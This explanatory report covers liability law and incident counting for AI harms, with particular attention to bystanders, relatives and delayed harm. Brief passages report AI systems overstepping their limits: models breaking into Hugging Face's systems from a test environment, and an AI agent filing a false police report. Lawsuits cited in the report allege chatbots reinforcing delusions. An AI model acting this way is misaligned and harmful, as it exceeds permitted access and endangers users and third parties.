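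A pedestrian hit by a driverless car can rely on Elmore directly, but the subject of a deepfake usually can't, because product liability mainly covers bodily injury and property damage. She would normally sue for invasion of privacy or defamation, and the most obvious defendant is whoever made the video, if she can identify them.

### Relatives, witnesses and lost trade

If the victim dies, two kinds of claim are possible. A *survival action* continues the claim the dead person could have brought, such as one for medical bills. A *wrongful death* action compensates relatives for their own losses. The old common law did not allow wrongful death claims, so statutes created them, beginning in England in 1846. Each statute lists the relatives who can sue. In California, those relatives can recover for lost support and companionship, but not for grief.

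If the victim survives, their spouse may be able to claim for *loss of consortium*, meaning lost companionship and affection. California refused to extend this to children in Borer v. American Airlines (1977), in which a falling light fitting had injured a mother of nine. Each child wanted $100,000, and the court was reluctant to let one injury produce ten claims.

Relatives who see an accident can sometimes claim for their own distress. In Dillon v. Legg (1968), a car killed a small girl while her mother and sister watched. Under the existing rule only the sister could claim, because she stood close enough to the car to be in danger herself and the mother stood a few yards farther away. The California Supreme Court thought this absurd and allowed the mother's claim. It told courts to consider how near the witness was to the accident, whether she saw it, and how closely she was related to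 the victim.

Courts applied these factors so flexibly that in Thing v. La Chusa (1989) the same court turned them into fixed requirements. The claimant must be closely related to the victim, be present and aware of the injury as it happens, and suffer more distress than an unrelated witness would. Maria Thing was nearby when a car hit her son, and she ran to the road and found him unconscious. She lost her claim because she had neither seen nor heard the accident.

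The requirement to be present fits car crashes better than it fits harm from chatbots. A father who finds his daughter dead in the morning, after she spent the night messaging a chatbot, would normally fail it, and nobody can say at what moment a months-long conversation caused the harm.

Finally, the *economic loss rule* excludes most people who lost only money. After a gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015, local businesses lost customers when thousands of residents moved away for months. In the Southern California Gas Leak Cases (2019), the state's Supreme Court held that the businesses could not recover in negligence because the leak had not damaged their property or injured them.

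The table applies these California rules to a driverless taxi that kills a cyclist because of a defect.

| Person | Loss | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist, through his estate | Medical bills before he died | Survival action |
| Widow and children | Support and companionship | Wrongful death |
| Sister who watched it happen | Serious distress | Bystander distress |
| Brother who heard by phone | Serious distress | None |
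| Close friend who watched it happen | Serious distress | None |
| Café where he had lunch every day | Lost trade | None |

The rules are easy to apply, but they measure grief poorly. In the Australian survey of people bereaved by suicide, more than a quarter of the worst-affected group were not relatives. The rules would exclude them, so they would be missing from any count of successful claimants. The economic loss rule would probably defeat an illustrator's claim over falling fees. Some illustrators have sued AI companies for copyright infringement instead, but copyright protects particular pictures, not the rates illustrators can charge.

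### When nobody can match victims to makers

Courts have two ways to handle harm that is too widespread or too old to trace. The first comes from Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980). Doctors had prescribed the drug DES to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage, and some of their daughters developed cancer many years later. Judith Sindell, one of the daughters, could not show which of about 200 manufacturers had made her mother's pills. The California Supreme Court let her sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay according to its share unless it could prove it hadn't made those pills.

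Suppose 100 daughters each have a $1 million injury, company A made half the pills, company B made 30%, and the other makers no longer exist. Under a later ruling, each company owes only its own share, so A would pay each daughter $500,000 and B would pay her $300,000. A's $50 million total is about right if its pills injured 50 of the women, even though it also pays the 50 it did not harm. Like an attributable fraction in epidemiology, *market-share liability* can be accurate in total without being accurate for any one person.

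Market-share liability depends on the products being interchangeable. DES makers used the same formula, so one company's pill was as dangerous as another's. Image generators differ in their safeguards, so if a victim could not trace a deepfake to the generator that made it, a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one of the same size.

The other tool is *public nuisance*, an unreasonable interference with a right that belongs to the public, such as the use of a road. Governments normally bring these cases and ask the defendant to pay for removing the danger, so they don't have to list victims. Ten California cities and counties used it to sue companies that had promoted lead paint for houses. They won $1.15 billion in 2013, an appeal court narrowed the award, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. But in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million award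 against the drug maker Johnson & Johnson over opioids, ruling that nuisance law did not cover the marketing of a lawful product.

Litigation against social media companies shows who might use such theories against AI developers. The federal proceeding involved thousands of claims in early 2026, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring, and the claimants included school districts and Native American tribes as well as the families of minors. A school district can claim for harm to a community by seeking the cost of extra counsellors.

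### The EU's new directive

The EU's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still covers older ones. The new directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a device or over the internet. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity.

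Any individual who suffers damage from a defective product can claim compensation, so bystanders don't need a special rule. Companies cannot claim for their own losses. Heirs, insurers who have paid out, and organisations acting for injured people can claim in the injured person's place.

The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property, and the loss of data, though not property or data used only for work. Personal injury now explicitly includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health". A user with chatbot-related psychosis could therefore claim without a physical injury. A woman left clinically depressed by a deepfake could perhaps claim too, if she can show that the software was defective. Ordinary unhappiness would not qualify. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial loss do not count by themselves, which excludes the rejected job applicant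 and the illustrators.

Information does not count as a product in product liability law, so a chatbot company may argue that a harmful answer is information. The victim's family may reply that the defect is in the software that produced it.

The directive leaves relatives' claims largely to national law. It requires compensation for all material losses resulting from a death, such as funeral costs, but national rules determine whether anyone receives money for grief. French courts have long compensated close relatives for grief. Germany introduced a bereavement payment only in 2017, for people who were especially close to the person who died, and presumes this of spouses, parents and children. If the same defective chatbot contributed to a death in each country, French and German courts might recognise different numbers of victims. It is unclear whether a mother who develops depression after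 her child's death could claim as an injured person in her own right.

The new rules on evidence may matter most to bystanders because, unlike the user, a stranger whom the user attacked cannot read the user's conversations. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely.

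The European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over carelessness involving AI, including in some cases of discrimination. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls for such a law, partly because of harm that AI agents have done during testing. The Product Liability Directive would probably not have helped Hugging Face when OpenAI's models broke into its systems from a test environment, because Hugging Face is a company and a model under test may not yet be on the market.

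### Who is suing over AI

Most of the best-known US cases come from families of users who died. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had spent months talking to characters on the company's app, Character.AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed, treating the app as a product for claims about its design but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. According to K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026), the ruling also let claims against an upstream technology provider proceed, so a developer may be liable even if another company's name is on the app.

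No jury heard Garcia's case. Law360's *P.J. v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* records that Google and Character Technologies agreed in January 2026 to settle suits over injuries to underage users, including the suicides of two teenagers. Garcia's suit was one of these, although Tech Justice Law, a legal group that helped bring it, still listed it as active in February.

The *First Amended Complaint* against OpenAI names Adam Raine's parents as plaintiffs "individually and as successors-in-interest" to their son. Their survival action is for what Adam suffered as a user victim, and their wrongful death claim is for what they lost as secondary victims. They also claim defective design and failure to warn. In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI attributed the death partly to Adam's misuse of ChatGPT. That defence is much harder to use against a bystander who never used the product.

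A San Francisco court is handling the Raine case together with similar ones. Of eight cases described in the motion to combine them, five concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation* later counted 19 combined cases. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more, which it expected to join them. One is over the suicide of a 15-year-old, and the other two are from recovering users who say ChatGPT made them psychotic. According to KQED, the families are still learning whether the law can hold the developer responsible.

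Suzanne Adams, 83, is the clearest bystander victim. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself at their home in Connecticut in August 2025. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT spent months reinforcing his delusion that she was a threat to him. Edelson PC (2026), the firm behind the suit, describes it as the first wrongful death case to link a chatbot to a homicide. The formal plaintiff is a bank acting for the estate (Courthouse News). The estate says OpenAI has refused to hand over the full history of Soelberg's conversations (Fortune, 2025), so the estate has had to plead without the best evidence.

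Soelberg's own estate has sued separately in federal court. In April 2026 a judge refused to pause that case while the state courts dealt with his mother's, because the state case might not settle everything, according to Daily Journal (2026). The state case concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing of his mother, a bystander, and the federal case concerns whether it contributed to the suicide of Soelberg, a user.

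Two people died in a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The widow of one says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it, and a woman he injured has also sued OpenAI (DeBois, 2026, *Victim of FSU mass shooting sues ChatGPT for role in crime*). OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also argues that the constitutional protection of free speech covers it, which the widow disputes (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

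These cases are harder than Elmore, where a loose drive shaft led directly to a crash. Here a gunman chose to act, and courts often treat a deliberate crime as breaking the chain of causation unless the defendant should have foreseen it. The families' best evidence would be conversations in which the danger was obvious. It is also disputed whether a chatbot is a product, because courts have usually regarded software as a service (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026). Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes a way around this, in which judges ask whether a particular feature, such as a warning or a default setting, works like a part of an ordinary product.

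State attorneys general can sue without naming a victim. Florida has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to CBS News, and Tech Policy Press reported that eight more states sued in October 2026. The following month, four non-profits asked a California court to restrain five groups of AI companies. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents that affected outsiders, including a false report that an AI agent made to the Philadelphia police. The suit seeks a court order, not damages, so those outsiders would receive nothing if it succeeded.

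### Bills that would help outsiders sue

Several US proposals would explicitly cover non-users. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, treats an AI system as a product and defines a claimant as "any person, including a class of persons" who brings a liability action (text published by the Senate Judiciary Committee). The bill would settle whether chatbots are products and whether bystanders can sue over them. In most design cases, claimants would still have to prove that the developer could have reduced a foreseeable risk by adopting a reasonable alternative design (Congress.wiki reproduces the test).

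In October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm done by AI agents (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The SAFE AI Act's three House sponsors, one of them a Republican, released a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*), though most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

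That wording fits an agent that breaks into a stranger's computer much better than it fits the Adams case. Soelberg killed his mother, and if ChatGPT contributed, it did so through what it told him. A court might not call that an action against her. Victims who used the product, such as Adam Raine, are not third parties and would have to rely on other laws.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, has drafted a strict liability bill for states or Congress to copy. It would allow class actions, let attorneys general seek penalties, and ban forced arbitration, in which a company's terms of use send disputes to a private arbitrator. The ban would mostly benefit users, since bystanders have not agreed to any terms. People whose injuries emerge slowly would gain more from the bill's time limit for suing, which is six years from when they discover the injury.

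### What a lawsuit counts

Courts can test causation far more closely than an incident database can. Lawyers can demand internal documents and chat records, experts can disagree under oath, and the company has a strong incentive to point out mistakes. If a jury finds that ChatGPT helped to cause a death, that will be better evidence than any number of news articles.

However, a court's standard of proof does not give an accurate count of the people harmed. None of the patients in the factory example could win, because the pollution raised their risk by only half. If it had multiplied their risk by 2.5, 500 exposed people would have fallen ill, 300 of them because of the factory. Each would have had a 60% chance that the factory caused their illness, so a court could have compensated all 500. Chatbot cases may avoid this problem when the conversations show how one person's plans developed,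 but not when the only evidence is that heavy users are more often unwell.

Most harm never reaches trial. US lawyers usually take injury cases for a share of the award, often a third. If a case costs $300,000 to prepare and has a one-in-four chance of success, the firm breaks even only if the award would be at least $3.6 million. Firms therefore favour cases of death or permanent injury. A class action can combine smaller claims, but a million customers who each lost five cents have a combined claim of $50,000, and a third of that, about $17,000, would barely cover the administrative costs.

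Secondary victims face a further test, because a statute has to include them. A wrongful death suit is filed only when someone has died and a person entitled to sue has a lawyer, so a count of five suits doesn't measure how many brothers, friends and classmates were badly affected.

Few lawsuits reach a verdict. When thousands of people sue over the same product, judges often hold a handful of test trials, called bellwethers, and lawyers use the results to settle the rest. The Character.AI suits ended before any trial, so no jury weighed the evidence. Researchers counting verdicts against the company would therefore find none, while a count of lawsuits would include allegations that no court had tested.

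The complaints are still useful to incident editors because plaintiffs must state who is suing, in what capacity and for which loss. A complaint therefore distinguishes a user who died from his parents. In the Raine case, an editor could copy three harmed parties from the first page and mark the claims as alleged.

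## How should harm that is delayed, disputed or never remedied be recorded?

Xiao and colleagues count Megan Garcia's suit against Character Technologies among the 176 incidents, out of 1,060, in which someone had begun legal action. Few of those cases ended during the study. It used entries submitted before December 2024, so it does not include the January 2026 settlement, and a reader would still take her case to be open. Any record of harm goes out of date like this, so a good one would at least show when someone last checked it, which AI incident databases mostly don't do.

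### A start date but no end date

Atherton and McGregor tell editors to give each incident a single date. For a crash or a faulty court filing, this is the day it happened. For continuing harm, it is the first documented instance, such as the first applicant a hiring tool unfairly rejected. If editors can't establish that, they use the date of a lawsuit or investigation, then the first public report, and the main source's publication date as a last resort. A class action filed in 2026 over a tool in use since 2021 is dated 2021, which seems right, because that is when people began missing out on jobs.

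The record has no field for the date the harm stopped, so a tool that an employer withdrew after a week and one that rejected people for five years each count as one incident in the year they began. In epidemiological terms, the database can measure *incidence* (new cases in a period) but not *prevalence* (cases that exist at a given time). If one unfair hiring tool came into use each year from 2021 to 2025 and each ran for three years, the incidence would be one a year, but applicants in 2023 would have faced three such tools at once.

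The totals for past years also keep growing, because an old harm that a journalist uncovers today goes under the year it began. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes this. It complicates comparisons between years. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the university's yearly AI report, gives 362 incidents for 2025 and 233 for 2024, a rise of 55%. The real rise was probably larger if the 2024 figure includes an extra year of late reports. If both figures were counted equally soon after the year ended, the percentage may be about right, although both numbers are too low.

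For incidents where Allmendinger and colleagues know both when the harm began and the date under which a database lists the incident, the listed date is a median of 117 days later. For a quarter of these incidents, the gap is at least 485 days.

### Disputed causes stay "alleged"

Editors can drop "allegedly" from a title once a court or regulator has formally found a violation. After a settlement in which the company admits nothing, Atherton and McGregor want editors to keep calling the wrongdoing alleged. That is accurate, since nobody has ruled on the question, but it means a case settled years ago is worded the same way as one about to go to trial.

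If later reporting undermines the claim that a video was a deepfake, editors revise the record and may reclassify the incident or remove it from the collection. This keeps false cases out of the totals, but researchers who used the old record would be better served if editors kept it and marked it "withdrawn", with the date and the reason.

### Can a reader tell an open case from a closed one?

Readers of an AI incident record usually can't tell the status of a case without reading the attached articles. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) lists the data fields of the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, and neither list includes case status. When editors of the AI Incident Database add a later source, such as news of a lawsuit or an apology, they change the description only if the source alters the essential event, the harm or the AI's part in it. They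 can add a dated line about a later development to the editor's note, but this is always optional.

The database also collects *incident responses*, which are concrete actions that someone takes because of an incident. Atherton and McGregor list six types: containment, correction, investigation, accountability, redress and governance change. Redress includes compensation, medical support, reinstatement and apologies, so a letter of apology and a million-dollar payment fall under the same type. Responses can come from regulators, courts and the harmed party as well as the company. A recorded response may therefore mean that the company has paid a family or that the family has sued the company.

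The absence of a response is even harder to interpret. The company may have settled privately, or reporters may have lost interest. *From Incidents to Insights* cites one prolific contributor who said they stopped looking for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing or when they ran out of time.

### Who gets an answer?

*From Incidents to Insights* is a study of what the database shows about the aftermath of harm. The researchers took all 962 incidents in the database in March 2025 and sorted the harmed parties into eight groups, which can overlap:

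- users
- participants, who had to deal with an AI system because they were doing something else, such as applying for a job
- the public, harmed in ordinary civic life that nobody can opt out of, such as walking down a street
- prominent people, such as celebrities whom someone impersonated
- vulnerable individuals, harmed because of a characteristic such as age or poverty
- employees
- organisations
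- nature

The public appeared in 39% of incidents, users in 35% and vulnerable individuals in 34%. A rejected job applicant counts as a "participant", so there is no need to argue over whether she "interacted" with the software. Relatives have no group, although one of the database's tags named a victim's family.

Editors had tagged 163 reports, on 48 of the incidents, as responses. Only five met the definition used at the time, which was an official public statement from whoever had built or deployed the system. One was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that posted racist messages within a day of its release in 2016. Another was a security company's report on a robot that had collided with a toddler. None of the five explained what the company had learnt or would do differently. The other 158 were indirect statements, which often blamed a user or another company, and reactions from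 outsiders such as parents and legislators. Many of the outsiders' actions would count as responses under the 2026 guide.

A harm can draw many responses without being remedied. After fake nude images of girls at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, circulated among students in 2023, editors tagged 21 responses to the incident. Parents organised meetings, and members of Congress reintroduced a bill on such images. But the police investigation struggled because officers had no copies of the images, and one girl and her mother complained that the law offered victims no recourse.

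The study's best-known finding, which the researchers call tentative, is that organisations get more substantive responses than individuals when no law compels a company to act. After Tay offended its users, Microsoft published a blog post. After a different incident harmed an organisation, Microsoft opened an inquiry within a month. The idea is plausible because a large organisation has lawyers and can take its business elsewhere. But the evidence is mainly a couple of incidents at one company, and they differed in many ways besides who was harmed.

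The researchers also found that a response was no more likely when there was an identifiable company to blame. Incidents in which one organisation had both built and deployed the system made up 45% of the database but only 33% of incidents with responses. That is 16 incidents instead of the expected 22 or so, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Incidents with no known developer or deployer made up 9% of the database but 29% of incidents with responses, a much larger difference. However, those responses came from outsiders, so the figure measures public protest and not how readily companies respond.

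The share of incidents that draw a response depends mostly on what counts as a response. The 48 incidents are 5% of the database. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used a language model to look for any action reported after the incident in 9,705 entries from three databases, and it found at least one in 71%. Their definition includes lawsuits, police investigations, apologies and denials. They used one article per entry, normally the first one linked, so they would miss compensation paid a year later. They also did not check whether companies had done what they announced. Xiao and colleagues looked specifically for remedies and found them in 15% of incidents. Most recorded incidents seem to draw some reaction, but few lead to a remedy for the victims.

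### Status codes from drug safety

Drug regulators dealt with a similar problem long ago. The international format for reporting suspected side effects has a field for the outcome of each reaction at the last observation, which can be recovered, recovering, not recovered, recovered with lasting effects, fatal or unknown. The separate "unknown" option keeps patients whom the doctor lost touch with from being mistaken for patients who got better. Recording the outcome as of the last observation also makes clear that it may change.

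A single code would not be enough for AI incidents, because a case can be closed in one respect and open in another. The table shows what the AI Incident Database records for each kind of unresolved harm and what a status field could add.

| Kind of unresolved harm | Recorded now | Possible status entry |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing | Date of first harm | End date, "continuing" or "unknown" |
| Disputed cause | "Allegedly" or similar wording | Disputed, admitted, or found by a court or regulator |
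| Unidentified victims | A class of people, without a number | Number identified, with an estimate of the rest |
| Without remedy | Any responses that editors attach | None known, promised, or received |

Garcia's case would then be recorded as an event that has ended, with named victims, an agreed settlement and no court decision on the cause. Editors would need to fill in the last row separately for each kind of victim, since a company may compensate a user but not a stranger whom that user attacked.

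The main argument against this is that it would add work for the small group of volunteers who maintain most of the database. But ten minutes a year on each of 1,460 incidents comes to only about 240 hours, or six weeks of one person's time, and a language model could do the initial search for later news. A status that nobody updates could also be worse than none, but a "last checked" date would show readers how old the information was.

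### Closing the count on a fixed day

Another solution is to stop counting after a set time. The US government's Fatality Analysis Reporting System includes a road death only if the person dies within 30 days of the crash. The National Safety Council, a non-profit, counts deaths up to a year after the crash and includes those off public roads, so its figure is higher.

With the 30-day limit, totals become final fairly quickly and officials can compare one year or state with another. The limit reduces accuracy only slightly, because most people who die of crash injuries die soon after the crash. Until 2005 France counted only deaths within six days, and statisticians added about 6% to make its figures comparable with those of countries that used 30 days.

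English law had a much longer limit until 1996. Nobody could be guilty of homicide if the victim died more than a year and a day after the injury. The rule made sense when doctors could not reliably trace a late death to an old wound. Parliament abolished it once doctors could do so and could also keep badly injured people alive for years.

A fixed time limit would suit driverless-car crashes, which should follow the same rule as other crashes. It would work badly for chatbots, because an editor would have to decide whether the 30 days began with the first conversation, the first dangerous reply or the last message. A conveniently short limit would also exclude the harm that takes longest to appear. It would be better for a database to publish the number of known victims of each year's incidents after one, two and three years, and to keep adding to the total.

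### Estimating victims who have yet to appear

At the end of each year, insurers must set money aside for accidents that have happened but that nobody has reported yet. They call these claims *incurred but not reported*, and usually estimate them with the *chain-ladder method*, which assumes that late claims will arrive in the same pattern as in the past.

The figures below are invented. They show how many victims of one kind of AI system were known at the end of 2025, grouped by the year the harm occurred.

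| Year of harm | Known after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 40 | 60 | 66 |
| 2024 | 60 | 90 | |
| 2025 | 80 | | |

Between the first and second years, the 2023 and 2024 groups together grew from 100 people to 150, a factor of 1.5. Between the second and third, the 2023 group grew from 60 to 66, a factor of 1.1. If the 2025 group grows at the same rates, it will reach 80 × 1.5 × 1.1 = 132, so 52 more victims are still to appear. The 2024 group should reach 99.

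The correction changes the trend as well as the total. Harm appears to fall in 2025 in the latest known figures (66, 90 and 80), but it rises in the projected totals (66, 99 and 132).

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* uses data from the AI Incident Database to estimate the usual delay between an event and its report, then adjusts recent counts for that delay before assessing whether a risk is growing. Epidemiologists call this *nowcasting* and use it during outbreaks, when counts for the latest days always look too low.

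The chain-ladder method assumes that people come forward at a steady speed, but publicity can change that speed. After a well-known lawsuit, families may recognise harm within months, where earlier families took two years. If so, the 80 known victims from 2025 are already as complete as a two-year count, the final total will be only 88, and the method has overestimated it by half.

Counting rules also need to be consistent. A growth factor that spans the OECD's change of method in 2024, or the AI Incident Database's new guide in 2026, would partly measure the change in rules.

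The table stops after three years, which assumes that nobody appears later. Insurers who expect very late claims multiply by a further "tail" factor, but someone has to guess it when no group is old enough to show it, and few AI products are old enough. A three-year table would have missed every daughter harmed by DES. The estimates also depend on small numbers. The factor of 1.1 rests on six people, and if there had been 12, the estimate for 2025 would be 144.

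For a new product with no reported victims, the method predicts that there will never be any, because it multiplies the number reported so far. Insurers then use a variant called the Bornhuetter–Ferguson method, which starts from an outside estimate of the total. With the factors above, about 61% of victims are known after a year and 39% are not. If a survey suggested that a new chatbot had harmed 100 people in its first year, the method would predict 39 more reports, regardless of how many people had already come forward.

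None of these methods covers people who never report, such as those who don't know that an AI system was involved. The figure of 132 is a forecast of what the record will eventually contain, and the number of people harmed may be much higher.

AI databases can't yet apply the correction to people because their records don't include a standard count of victims or the date when each became known. Editors could start by recording the date and the number of known victims each time they add a report.

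## What goes wrong when only users are counted?

Many records count only users, whom a company can easily find, and correcting for late reports can't add the people these records exclude by design. In the ambulance example, a user-only count would be zero. When a system harms both users and other people, a user-only count can also rank it wrongly against other systems.

Suppose two AI systems each have a million users.

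| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Users harmed | 100 | 10 |
| Other people harmed | 0 | 400 |
| Everyone harmed | 100 | 410 |

If the injuries are equally serious, a user-only count makes A look ten times worse than B, while the full count makes B look about four times worse than A. A regulator who relied on the user-only count and had time to investigate only one system would pick the wrong one. B's maker could also truthfully advertise that its system harms one user in 100,000.

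### Four separate errors

The simplest error is *omitted victims*, in this case the 400 people missing from B's total. A form with space to record them would help only if someone could find them.

Another problem is using the *wrong denominator*. A risk is the number of people harmed divided by the number who could have been harmed. For B's users, that is 10 in a million. The other 400 victims were not users, so dividing by the million users doesn't measure their risk. If B could have harmed 4 million outsiders, each faced a risk of 100 in a million, ten times a user's risk. If it could have harmed 80 million, the risk was 5 in a million, half a user's. Dividing all the harm by the number of users also makes a system look safer as it gains users. If another million people sign up for B but hardly use it, and the number of victims stays the same, its harm rate halves although nobody is safer.

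*Unequal reporting* distorts even a count that is open to everyone. Suppose the makers of A and B each hear from 80% of their harmed users, who can complain inside the app, but B's maker hears from only 5% of harmed outsiders, many of whom don't know which company to contact. The totals are then 80 for A and 28 for B, and A still looks almost three times worse. Anyone who knew both percentages could correct the totals, but there is no list of outsiders from which to estimate the 5%. Gaps in press coverage further distort incident databases.

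The last error is *misdirected effort*. Suppose B's engineers have time to prevent either five injuries to users or 100 injuries to outsiders, but not both. A manager whose bonus depends on reducing user harm will choose the first, which halves the official figure but reduces the real total only from 410 to 405. The same manager might approve a feature that spares five users and injures 50 more outsiders. There is some evidence that published figures change behaviour. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings.

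### Cars built around the people inside

Car safety shows what can happen when a rating covers only the people who use the product. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has published crash-test information since 1978 to help buyers compare new cars. NHTSA (2024) acknowledges that the programme has historically focused on protecting the people inside the car. Annual deaths among occupants of passenger vehicles fell from 32,043 in 2001 to 26,325 in 2021, which NHTSA partly credits to the programme. Over the same period, annual pedestrian deaths rose from 4,901 to 7,388, offsetting more than two-fifths of the fall in occupant deaths.

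The ratings may not have caused the rise. The New York Times' *The deadly rise of giant trucks and SUVs* notes that most other wealthy countries have not had a similar increase, so mobile phones are unlikely to be the whole explanation. It also reports that larger vehicles have received much less scrutiny than drunk or distracted driving.

In *The “Arms Race” on American Roads* (2002), the economist Michelle White measured the trade-off between the safety of people inside large vehicles and that of everyone else. She used police-reported US crashes from 1995 to 1999 to estimate how the chance of a death in one vehicle depended on the type of the other, allowing for factors such as weather, speeding, seat belts and drivers' ages. She found that when light trucks replaced cars, about 1,400 fewer crashes a year killed people in the trucks, but 3,700 more killed people in smaller vehicles, on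 foot or on bicycles. That is roughly 2.5 additional fatal crashes for each one avoided.

The published version, *The "Arms Race" on American Roads* (2004), finds a higher ratio of at least 4.3 additional fatal crashes involving others for each fatal crash that people in large vehicles avoid. The ratio counts fatal crashes rather than deaths, and the change from the earlier figure suggests that its exact value is uncertain. Both versions find an effect in the same direction, and a rating that covers only occupants would record either result as an improvement.

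White's 2002 paper also describes a hypothetical town with 1,000 vehicles and ten two-vehicle crashes a year. A crash costs $15 if both vehicles are light, $10 if both are heavy, and $25 if one is heavy and one is light. The town's crashes cost $150 a year when every vehicle is light, $100 when every vehicle is heavy, and $190 when 40% are heavy. Drivers in the town would therefore be safer if they all switched to heavy vehicles. But pedestrians and cyclists, whom White treats as very light vehicles, can't switch.

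Newer vehicles do less damage to the cars they hit. *Supersizing vehicles offers minimal safety benefits* (2025), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, compares crashes between fairly new vehicles in two periods. In 2011–16, people in cars were 90% more likely to die in a crash with an SUV weighing over 5,000 pounds than in a crash with another car, but in 2017–22 they were only 20% more likely. Manufacturers had redesigned the front ends of SUVs and pickups under a voluntary agreement that IIHS helped to arrange after years of studying how vehicles damage each other. Weight still matters for pickups. Adding 500 pounds to an already heavy pickup prevents at most one death among its drivers per million registered vehicles a year, and causes seven more deaths in the cars these pickups hit. The comparison doesn't cover pedestrians.

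NHTSA has now added pedestrian protection to its programme. Testers fire model heads and legs at the front of a vehicle to simulate a pedestrian being hit at 25 mph, and the vehicle passes if it scores at least 60% of the available points. NHTSA (2025) postponed the assessments by a year, and the first results appeared in September 2026. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results*, 102 models from ten manufacturers met the criteria. Manufacturers submit their own test data, which NHTSA checks for selected vehicles, and the website shows when a manufacturer has submitted nothing. Buyers can compare occupant protection by stars, but for pedestrian protection they see only a pass or a fail, a format NHTSA says is temporary.

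### What OpenAI publishes about its users

Chatbot companies' own figures also cover only users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of crisis in a given week. The last column uses The Decoder's conversion, which assumes 800 million weekly users.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
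| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

These appear to be OpenAI's latest such figures. They can't be added together because some users show more than one sign. They also don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, since many of these users would have been ill without it.

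OpenAI warns that catching most real cases with its detection system means accepting some false alarms. Because the signs are so rare, false alarms could make up much of the total. If the system wrongly flagged one in 2,000 users as possibly psychotic or manic, about 400,000 of the 560,000 would be false alarms.

The figures leave out anyone a user harms. Stein-Erik Soelberg, whose delusions ChatGPT allegedly reinforced, could have added at most one person to the weekly psychosis figure, and his mother, whom he killed, could not have been counted in any of the figures. They also leave out relatives who gave up work to care for someone in crisis.

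OpenAI could probably publish the share of users whose messages suggest danger to another person. Its safety work in 2026 covers conversations that suggest harm to others as well as self-harm, so it must have some way to recognise them. The figure would be rough and include many false alarms, but it would be a start on counting bystanders.

### Which harms companies tell investors about

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must also file reports for investors that describe their *material* risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. They have to include a harm to outsiders only if it could cost the company money. Some economists argue that this is enough, because serious harm to other people eventually leads to lawsuits, fines or lost sales.

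Allmendinger and colleagues tested this by comparing incidents with what the companies involved had disclosed. They collected 9,001 incidents recorded between January 2016 and September 2026, and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. They used language models to assign each incident one of the 24 risk types in MIT's domain taxonomy and to identify the same types in the filings. On a sample of 100 incidents, the main model and a human coder agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92.

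For 1,901 incidents, at least one company involved had filings from both before and after the event. In 950 of these, or half, no company involved had disclosed that type of risk before or after. In another 845, a company had disclosed it both times. In only 99 did the risk first appear in filings afterwards, and in the remaining seven the company had dropped an earlier warning. Companies reported the incident itself in fewer than 2% of cases.

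What the companies left out depended on the kind of harm and who suffered it:

| Incidents | Type of risk never disclosed |
|---|---|
| System failures, such as errors and attacks on the AI | 33% |
| Harm to individuals or organisations | 41% |
| Harm to groups of people | 53% |
| Harm to society | 78% |
| Social system harms | 98% |

*Social system harms* are damage to the public's sources of information, large-scale disinformation or surveillance, and the concentration of power. Companies have become much more open about other risks. The share of all incidents that involved an undisclosed risk fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but the share for social system harms has been 96% since 2024.

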